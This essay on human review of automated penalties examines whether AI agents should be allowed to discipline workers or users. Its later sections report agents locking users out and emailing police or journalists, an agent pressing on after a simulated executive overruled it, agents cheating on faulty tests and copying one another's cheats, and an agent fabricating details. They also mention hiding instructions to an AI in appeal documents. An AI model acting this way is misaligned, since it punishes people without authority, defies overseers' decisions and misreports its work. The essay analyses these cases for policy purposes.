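Screeners investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those given that label by mistake. They dismissed the other 43%, even though each dismissal needed a supervisor's approval.

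The screeners were much better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers then visited the families and offered services to more than half of those whose scores should have been higher and 15% of the others, so the screeners had probably seen real problems.

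Screeners did less well with scores that were too high, which are the errors that get innocent people punished. They showed no clear sign of noticing these scores, except at the top of the scale.

The benefits fraud check described earlier flagged 900 people who had broken the rules and 1,980 who had not. If its reviewers did as well as these screeners did with the mandatory label, they would confirm 66% of the first group and 57% of the second, imposing 594 correct penalties and 1,129 wrongful ones. They would spare 851 innocent people, but the share of penalties that were correct would rise only from 31% to 34%. The comparison is rough, since a family with a miscalculated score may still have needed an investigation, but it suggests that reviewers can catch many errors and still leave most penalties wrong.

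De-Arteaga and colleagues offer several reasons why the screeners did not simply follow the score. The screeners could still open the county's records, which contained the correct history even when the software had misread it, and they had time to look. They had also learned the job before the software arrived, so newer staff who have always worked with a score might do worse. These explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them separately.

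Green mentions this study as an exception and cites another study in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgements worse. The two findings can both be true if the conditions of the work matter more than whether a human is present.

### Judges who often disagree with the software

Judges have more independence than almost any other reviewer, and they often override software recommendations. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on courts that give judges a computer's assessment of a defendant's risk, and finds no sign that judges relied on the software too much. In the only randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891, judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time. Other studies also found frequent overrides, and one found that the software's influence on sentencing fell over time.

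Judges' disagreement with the software did not improve their decisions. In the trial, judges who saw the recommendations made about as many mistakes as judges who did not. A study of sentencing found that judges tended to be more lenient than the software recommended towards defendants who were married or employed, but gave Black defendants longer sentences than it recommended.

Some judges do improve on the algorithm when they override it, although Angelova and colleagues found that most do worse. The successful minority were less likely to release people facing violent charges or with aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts little. The sample had only 62 judges, but the difference makes sense, because extra information helps only if the reviewer knows which parts of it matter.

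Removing the judges might not have helped either. One analysis of bail decisions found that the software's recommendations were wrong more often than the judges' own decisions, and harsher than necessary.

Given this research, the override rate is a poor measure of human review. Green notes that some official guidance treats a decision as automated if the reviewer agrees with the software too often. A platform could pass that test by having its staff overturn 30% of suspensions at random.

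Other reviewers may also lack the judges' independence. A judge hears from both sides, decides in public and has a secure job. A contractor who reviews courier accounts may have none of these advantages, so the absence of automation bias in court is weak evidence that platform reviewers avoid it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, officials made the decisions and still wrongly penalised tens of thousands of families. From 2013 the tax authority used software to score applications for childcare benefit, and officials examined those with the highest risk scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the software counted lacking Dutch nationality as a risk factor. The officials received no information about why an application had scored high.

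They then applied a harsh rule that let the authority demand back the whole year's benefit if parents had underpaid their own share of childcare costs or couldn't document a payment. A family that had received €10,000 and failed to pay €200 of its own share could owe the full €10,000. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted this reading of the law until 2019, so an appeal often changed nothing. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the treatment of the parents in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

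Software was only one part of the scandal, and better software would not have prevented it. Officials also stopped payments to parents for using a childminding agency that was under suspicion. An official who read every file carefully would still have sent out ruinous demands, because the rule itself was at fault.

Reviewers also can't see bias in how software selects cases if they look at one file at a time. Suppose 10% of families make a small paperwork mistake, whatever their nationality. The software sends officials the files of 400 of every 1,000 families without Dutch nationality and 100 of every 1,000 with it. If mistakes are equally common among the selected files, the officials will find 40 in the first group and 10 in the second. Each finding is accurate, but families in the first group are four times as likely to receive a penalty. The results may even seem to confirm that families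 without Dutch nationality cheat more. To discover that they don't, someone would have to compare the groups or check a random sample of families the software did not select.

### Conditions for an effective review

A review is most likely to catch wrongful penalties when the reviewer has enough time, can see the evidence, can reverse the decision, may consider any relevant fact, and loses nothing by disagreeing. Researchers have not tested these conditions one at a time, so nobody knows which contributes most. But the reviews that failed in this record usually lacked at least one of them.

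Time is the easiest to measure. A manager who handles 300 cases in an eight-hour shift has 96 seconds for each, which is too little to phone anyone. If reviewers spent 20 minutes on each of the 2,880 flags in the fraud example, they would need 960 hours, which would cost £28,800 at £30 an hour. If they did as well as the Allegheny screeners, they would spare 851 innocent people a £500 penalty each, or about £425,000 in total. Even fairly mediocre review could therefore be worth its cost, though the operator would pay for it and other people would get most of the benefit.

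To catch a wrong penalty, a reviewer needs more evidence than the software's conclusion. Traffic cameras are a favourable case because they provide photographs. In Queensland, software picks out photographs of drivers who seem to be holding a phone or not wearing a seat belt, and people check them before anyone gets a fine. A reviewer can see whether the object is a phone or a wallet. When the facts are not in the file, she needs to hear from the person accused. Australian officials, for example, dropped many suspected failures by job seekers after speaking to them.

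Layered checks like Queensland's can also produce useful error counts if the operator publishes the results of each stage. Suppose software selects 10,000 photographs, reviewers reject 2,000, and drivers later get 80 of the remaining 8,000 fines cancelled. The reviewers then judged 20% of the software's selections to be wrong, and at least 1% of the fines they approved were wrong too.

The power to reverse a penalty does little good if the rules stop reviewers from considering the facts that would justify a reversal. Uber Eats' reviewers and Michigan's fraud investigators both worked under such rules. Reviewers need permission to consider facts that the designers of the process did not anticipate, such as a flooded road.

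The last condition is about incentives. In Allegheny County, a screener needed a supervisor's approval to reject the mandatory label but not to accept it, so agreeing with the software was always less work. The extra step for rejections may be reasonable when the danger is leaving a child in an abusive home. For penalties, an operator could require reviewers to give written reasons whether they uphold or reverse the penalty. It could also have them record their own view before they see the software's recommendation, which Green reports can improve decisions.

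An operator could test whether its reviewers catch mistakes by giving them cases whose correct answer it already knows. For example, it could mix 100 wrongful suspensions and 100 justified ones into their normal work, without letting the test decisions take effect. If reviewers reversed 70 of the wrongful suspensions and 10 of the justified ones, they could tell the difference. Reversing 30 of each would be no better than chance, even though a 30% reversal rate would make the reviewers look independent.

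## AI agents with power to penalise people

There is little direct evidence on how AI agents behave when they can penalise people. Most of it comes from safety tests in invented scenarios, reports about one shop in San Francisco, and a study of account penalties by older moderation software. None of it gives an error rate like those for Michigan's fraud findings or HMRC's suspensions, so arguments for or against giving agents enforcement authority rely largely on the record of simpler software.

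### Agents that report users or lock them out

In tests, some agents have acted against their own users without being told to. Anthropic studied this in its Claude 4 models for their 2025 system card, a document about the models' abilities and risks. According to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Claude Opus 4 frequently took drastic steps when the user was doing something seriously wrong, the model could run commands on a computer, and its instructions included a phrase such as "take initiative". These steps included locking the user out of systems and sending mass emails to journalists and the police.

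The system card also reports a test in which an AI auditor posed as the user in 414 simulated conversations. A classifier then searched the transcripts for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested. It found 58 cases for Claude Opus 4, about one for every seven conversations. It found 45 for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, 42 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 36 for the newer Claude Sonnet 4. So newer models did not always take such actions more often, although Opus 4's actions were often more extreme.

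These counts are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use, because the auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and could even write the opening of the model's answer. High-impact actions also include many things that aren't penalties. Anthropic points out that the comparison between models is more informative than the totals.

Scenarios with a guilty user also can't show how often an agent would penalise an innocent one. A better test would include people who only look guilty, such as a bookkeeper who transfers company money to her own account to reimburse herself for an expense. If an agent locked out 40% of real thieves and 20% of honest bookkeepers, and 1% of bookkeepers were thieves, only 2% of its lockouts would be correct.

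Models other than Claude also behave this way. SnitchBench gives various models an email account and evidence of crimes such as pharmaceutical fraud, and records whether they contact the authorities or the press. Dubach's *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out* quotes a description of SnitchBench that concludes the problem is more common than people assumed. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* found that how often models do this varies widely between model families. *Investigating Alignment Conflicts in Tool-Calling Enabled LLMs* tested open-source models on 128 scenarios in which confidential documents contained something alarming. The models overrode their instructions up to 47.7% of the time, though that figure includes leaking data and tampering with evidence as well as reporting misconduct.

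An agent may also persist after a person overrules it. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes an Anthropic simulation in which Claude warned the company's leaders that a new model seemed to have failed a safety test. A simulated chief executive reviewed the evidence and rejected the warning. Claude then helped an employee challenge the decision and coached her on whistleblowing. Anthropic called this "clear misaligned behaviour". Human review of a penalty works only if the agent accepts the reviewer's decision, even in cases like this one, where many readers will sympathise with the agent. An agent that doesn't accept the decision might look for another way to remove a courier it is sure is a fraudster.

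### An AI manager dismisses a worker

In April 2026 Andon Labs, an AI research startup, gave an agent called Luna US$100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop in San Francisco. Luna hired the staff and wrote their handbook, under which three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. In August a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts lost the job. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Andon Labs believes this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human.

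Perrigo (2026), in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers*, covered the dismissal in TIME under a headline stating that Claude had "Fired One". Other accounts show how much people contributed:

1. Luna lost track of the handbook and formally recorded only 6 of the 17 late arrivals, according to the Japanese news site TechFeed.
2. Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the rules and to consider whether the worker was "really the right fit".
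3. Luna first recommended a formal warning. A member of staff told it that the worker had already received warnings, and after further prompting it agreed to dismissal, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*.
4. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, reports Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Luna had advised that a person should tell the worker in a conversation, according to Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI*.

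Luna only recommended a penalty, so the dismissal was not an automated sanction. According to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, Andon Labs describes a looser arrangement, in which people step in only if the agent decides something illegal or unethical. In this case they stepped in because the agent was too slow.

The prompting makes it hard to tell who made this decision. A manager who asks whether a late worker is really the right fit has hinted at the answer. Andon Labs replayed the scenario with other models and concluded that the most advanced ones would have reached the same verdict, while weaker ones would have hesitated more. Andon Labs could learn more by giving one model the same file many times, with either a neutral question, a hint to keep the worker or a hint to dismiss them. If the recommendation followed the hint, the agent would be justifying a decision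 made by the person asking.

The dismissal was probably fair, at least on the attendance record. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thinks a human boss would have acted much sooner. The poor records are more worrying, because an agent that fails to log 11 late arrivals could also lose a message about a cancelled train. The long delay may also have led the worker to think that lateness didn't matter much. Stan reports that Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training for months without taking contractual action.

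Luna also combined roles that are usually separate. According to Moneywise, it could watch staff through security cameras, and it updated the handbook after seeing an employee use a phone during a quiet period. An agent that writes the rules, watches for violations and recommends the penalties can easily make a new rule to fit one person's behaviour. In a larger company, a human resources department might object to such a rule.

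Andon Labs limited the possible harm by employing the staff itself, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection, as Fortune (2026) reports. A company that wanted to cut its wage bill might give an agent different goals. Petersson has warned that developers are increasingly training models "to be more ruthless and follow goals".

A year before the dismissal, Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that its agents were "clearly not ready for managing businesses by themselves" and struggled with long-term planning. Models have improved much since, but forgetting a handbook is the same kind of failure. Luna's model has also changed. Reports from August name either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, while a display in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* named Claude Fable 5.2 in December 2026. If stronger models are more likely to dismiss people, an upgrade could make Luna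 stricter even if the handbook stayed the same.

### Account suspensions by moderation software

Social media companies penalise far more people than any AI manager. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (Grimm, 2026) analysed the European Union's database of moderation decisions for the second half of 2025. Each month, platforms reported more than 20 million account suspensions and 10 million terminations. Meta was responsible for the vast majority. Many of these accounts were presumably fake or sent spam, but if even 1% of the suspensions were wrong, that would be more than 200,000 wrongful suspensions a month.

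Grimm also describes receiving three penalties or warnings. In October 2021, Grimm tweeted about looking forward to seeing the heads of three oil companies face capital punishment for genocide. Within seconds, Twitter's software removed the tweet and locked the account. Twitter's rules prohibited wishing serious harm on people, so the penalty may well have been correct. Grimm appealed through a form that allowed about as many characters as a tweet, and three days later received a rejection in an email template that nobody had filled in. Grimm appealed again through a longer form, heard nothing for three weeks, then withdrew the appeal and deleted the tweet to get the account back.

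Users who admitted guilt could regain access to their locked accounts within hours, while those who appealed stayed locked out for days. Under such rules, even people who did nothing wrong have a reason to confess, so a low number of appeals is poor evidence that the penalties are accurate.

In July 2022 Grimm asked DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, for a crucified pope in the style of the painter Francis Bacon. Grimm received a warning that the request "may not follow" the content policy, along with a threat of automatic suspension after further violations, but the warning did not identify the violation. In March 2024 Pinterest removed five images from Grimm's collection. It named the rule but linked only to blurred copies, available for seven days, and never said how many violations would lead to a user losing the account.

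One person experienced these penalties and also chose which ones to study, so the account can't show how often such systems are wrong. The software was also much simpler than today's agents. A recent model would probably recognise that Bacon painted popes and crucifixions, and it could explain which part of a request was the problem. It could not have changed Twitter's character limit or the extra days without an account, because Twitter chose those.

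### Mistakes that spread between agents

An operator can use other agents to check one agent's work for errors. This helps most if the agents make different mistakes, but an experiment on cheating suggests that they may not.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade cheating, so an honest agent had to submit code that failed or report the fault. In the first experiment, 7% of agents that worked alone cheated. In teams with a shared record, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

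Some agents copied cheats that had been caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw the cheats in the record also cheated. In another, copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Agents may have learned a working method from the record, as well as taking it as a sign that the team tolerated cheating.

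An agent that handles benefit cases might find a similar shortcut, such as treating an unanswered letter as fraud to close cases quickly, and other agents that read its files might copy it. A successful appeal would then correct one case but leave the shortcut in the files. This is a guess, since Vaid tested only programming tasks, and cheating on a test differs from misjudging a person.

Checks by several AI agents could be much less effective if the agents copy one another. If three agents each approve 10% of the wrongful suspensions they see, and their mistakes are independent, all three will approve only 1 in 1,000. If the second and third copy the first, all three will approve 100 in 1,000.

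The experiments also suggest some remedies. An agent that cheated on one problem was much more likely to cheat on the next in the same conversation, but a fresh agent given only the first agent's written notes was barely affected. A warning from an honest agent reduced cheating, and a second warning eliminated most of the rest, although warnings helped much less once a cheat had been accepted into the record. Results also depended on the model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A reviewing agent should therefore start without the first agent's conclusion and preferably run on a different model. But neither step helps if both agents rely on the same wrong timestamp from a courier's phone.

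### Arguments for giving agents more authority

In most of the cases so far, the software compared a number with a threshold. A language model can also read a message from a restaurant about a broken oven, notice that three other couriers waited there at the same time, and excuse Ana's late orders. *AIs as Whistleblowers* similarly argues that AI systems working inside companies may see evidence of misconduct that no human colleague has, because they can read files, chat messages and activity logs. In its example, an agent discovers that its user has switched off security alerts and created a way to move data out of the company, with no stated reason. It then uses the firm's own whistleblowing channel to pass on what it found.

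That is a good argument for letting agents raise concerns, but it doesn't show that they should impose penalties, because the agent in the example leaves the decision to someone else. Giving agents more context also means more monitoring, since an agent can excuse a gap in someone's work only if it knows why the gap occurred. France's data protection regulator objected that Amazon's scanners might force workers to justify every interruption, and an agent that reads everyone's messages would monitor them far more closely.

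Agents can also write specific notices. An agent could list the disputed orders in Ana's first language, attach the records and answer her questions at any hour. Older software could have done some of this, but Michigan's agency chose to remove facts about the allegation from its form.

The biggest potential benefit of using AI agents may be cheap hearings. If 5% of the 20 million suspended account holders appealed each month, and a human reviewer spent ten minutes on each case, the reviews would take about 167,000 hours. At £30 an hour, that would cost £5 million a month, which the largest platforms could easily afford. Hearing all 20 million people before suspension would take 3.3 million hours and cost £100 million a month. AI would make much more difference to these earlier hearings, which are also worth more to the person accused.

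### Arguments against it

Citron's warning that one error in code affects everyone also applies to a language model. If 50 managers each handle 100 cases and each has a 2% chance of misreading a rule, the expected number of misjudged cases is 100. A single agent with the same 2% chance that handles all 5,000 cases has the same expected number, but it misjudges either none of them or all 5,000. Lost income is easier to replace when errors are small and scattered, because friends and charities can help one family more easily than a whole town.

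If somebody notices an agent's error, the operator can correct it everywhere at once and rerun the old cases, while retraining 50 managers is slow. Michigan could have switched off its automated fraud findings on the day a judge first identified a fault, but took more than a year to do so.

There is also a risk that an agent will convincingly explain a decision based on a bad measurement. Moneywise reports that Luna told an interviewer why it had chosen a brand of tea for the shop, although the shop doesn't sell tea. Minutes later, it admitted in an email to "fabricating plausible-sounding details under conversational pressure". Vaid also notes research showing that a model's written reasoning can leave out the real causes of its actions. If Ana's phone had logged two deliveries late, a thoughtful letter about her 88% would be as wrong as a blunt one. The UK AI Security Institute reported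 in December 2026 that recent models are becoming harder to monitor, so checking their reasoning could also become more difficult.

People also invent reasons for their decisions. Even a false reason gives Ana something to disprove if it names particular orders. An operator should judge an agent's explanations by whether they lead to records the worker can check. The operator could plant errors in the measurements and count how often the agent finds them or writes a fluent justification that accepts them.

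Automation can also remove people who would refuse to carry out a wrongful penalty, and an obedient agent in their place would not hesitate or raise concerns. In Michigan, consultants complained that benefits staff were reluctant to find people guilty of fraud, and staff later warned the agency's director that the software was making such findings too often.

The whistleblowing tests suggest that agents won't always obey, so some of this protection could survive, but it would be unreliable. The rate of whistleblowing varies so much between model families that an operator could choose one that obeys. Developers also have reasons to train whistleblowing out of their models, as Anthropic's reaction to its simulation shows.

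An agent that refuses to suspend someone and tells a manager why leaves that person's income intact, whereas an agent that locks someone out because it disagrees with its instructions imposes a penalty that nobody authorised. Developers could encourage agents to refuse wrongful penalties without encouraging them to impose unauthorised ones. The whistleblowing tests would need to score refusals and unauthorised actions separately to show whether this works.

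### A ladder of authority

The choice is wider than full authority or none. The table shows five levels of authority, using Ana's late deliveries as an example.

| Authority | What the agent could do to Ana |
|---|---|
| Flag | Ask a manager to look at her record |
| Recommend | Propose a seven-day suspension for the manager to approve |
| Short reversible hold | Block her for up to 24 hours while someone checks |
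| Penalty after a hearing | Listen to her, then suspend her, with an appeal to a person |
| Final penalty | Close her account with no appeal |

Several of the worst failures began with a flag. The Dutch tax authority's software only chose which families' files officials would examine, but families without Dutch nationality faced more scrutiny as a result. HMRC meant its travel data only to start enquiries, but temporary staff stopped payments on the basis of it. An operator that lets an agent flag people therefore needs to check a random sample of the people the agent didn't flag, and to prevent anyone from imposing a penalty based on the flag alone. It should also restrict who receives the flags, because an email to the police or a newspaper can't be taken back if the accusation is false, even though it formally leaves the decision to others.

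The safety of an agent's recommendation depends on the person who approves it, and that approval can be largely symbolic, as a Dutch court found in three of the four Uber drivers' cases. The Andon Market case raises another risk, that a manager who already wants to dismiss someone can keep asking the agent until it recommends dismissal, then present the result as the software's advice. A complete log of the prompts would let a tribunal see the repeated requests.

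A short hold can be justified on weaker evidence than a long suspension, especially when waiting could be dangerous. In the earlier example, where a missed fraud cost £100, a seven-day suspension was worthwhile only if the person was at least 84% likely to be guilty. A one-day hold costs about £91, including the platform's £20 in support and recruitment costs. If one day is enough to check the case and prevent the fraud, the threshold drops to 48%. The person flagged by the fraud software was only 31% likely to be guilty, so even a one-day hold would not be justified. But if a passenger reports that a driver seems drunk, and letting a drunk driver continue would cause £10,000 of expected harm, a hold is worthwhile if the chance that the driver is drunk is above about 1%.

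These figures apply only if the hold is short, but the Seattle drivers who got their accounts back had waited a median of 111 days. A hold should therefore end automatically unless a person renews it and gives a reason. Paying workers for the lost time would also discourage operators from using holds as punishment. For platform workers in the EU, the Platform Work Directive would rule out even this level.

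Letting an agent hold the hearing and then impose the penalty raises the same problems as Ayyub's case. Uber Eats' reviewers could consider only five matters, and an agent instructed to consider only those five would also ignore his explanations. The agent would have to treat silence as a lack of information, unlike Michigan's software, and cope with people who explain themselves badly, for example because of mental illness or poor literacy. A hearing also depends on the file, and Luna's file left out most of the events that mattered. Even an agent that met all these requirements might be unlawful, because the Australian tribunal held that a human must weigh a driver's case.

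No evidence supports giving an agent the power to impose a final penalty. Michigan's agency and HMRC both found that most of the penalties they rechecked were wrong, and they could correct them only because the decisions were not yet final. Better software might make fewer mistakes, but without an appeal or a later audit, the operator would have no reliable way of knowing whether it did.

### AI as appeal judge

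AI could decide appeals as well as impose penalties. The safest version would allow an agent to grant appeals but not refuse them, so no innocent person would lose an appeal because of software. If 400 of 1,000 appeals came from innocent people, and the agent granted 70% of those and 5% of the rest, it would immediately lift the penalties on 280 innocent people and 30 violators. Human reviewers would hear the remaining 690 cases, which is 31% fewer than they would hear without the agent.

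Allowing the agent to refuse appeals would save much more work, but it would leave 120 innocent people without a remedy. The one-way version is still unsuitable when those 30 violators could hurt someone, such as when drivers are accused of assault. In these cases, the agent could assemble the evidence and leave the decision to a person.

People would quickly learn what kind of appeal an AI agent accepts. Claimants already use AI to write their cases, so an agent that is more likely to accept polished appeals would favour people with better software. An operator could test for this by submitting the same facts in plain and polished versions and comparing the decisions. The operator should also check whether appellants can win by hiding instructions to the agent in their documents.

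An AI appeal is independent only if an independent body runs it. If Uber used one model to penalise a driver and another to hear the appeal, Uber would still write the instructions for both, and the process would remain an internal review. Without outside control, an AI appeal could become a faster version of the form that rejected Grimm. A tribunal or labour office could instead run its own agent, give it the raw records rather than the company's conclusion, and publish how often people overturn the agent's decisions.

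Agents may be more useful for finding the causes of errors than for ruling on individual appeals. In Michigan, each judge's ruling cancelled only one penalty. An agent that read every appeal might have reported that, say, 500 people had sent faxes the system couldn't open. The agent wouldn't have needed power over anyone, but someone with the power to stop the penalties would have had to read its report.

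### The delayed rules of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including software that employers use to dismiss people or evaluate their work, and software that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. The companies and agencies involved have extra duties, such as keeping records and designing the system so that people can oversee and override it.

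These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI has moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new date covers both employment and access to essential services. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

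The delay was partly because companies didn't yet have the technical standards and guidelines they needed to comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. This reason has some merit, since a vague duty of human oversight could lead to more reviewers who approve everything. The delay also gives employers 16 more months to build agents into their disciplinary systems before the duties apply, and those systems may be hard to change afterwards.

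Even then, the rules won't cover every tool. Lewis Silkin notes that not all AI systems used in employment count as high-risk. The amendments do help in one respect, by widening the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. An agency has to be able to compare nationalities to find out whether its software selects too many families of one nationality.

The AI Act does not prohibit an AI agent from dismissing someone. The Platform Work Directive goes further, but only for platform workers. If an employer opened a shop like Andon Market in Paris today, its staff would be protected by ordinary employment law and the GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions. Until December 2027, the Act's high-risk duties would not require the employer to keep a record of how the agent reached its recommendation.
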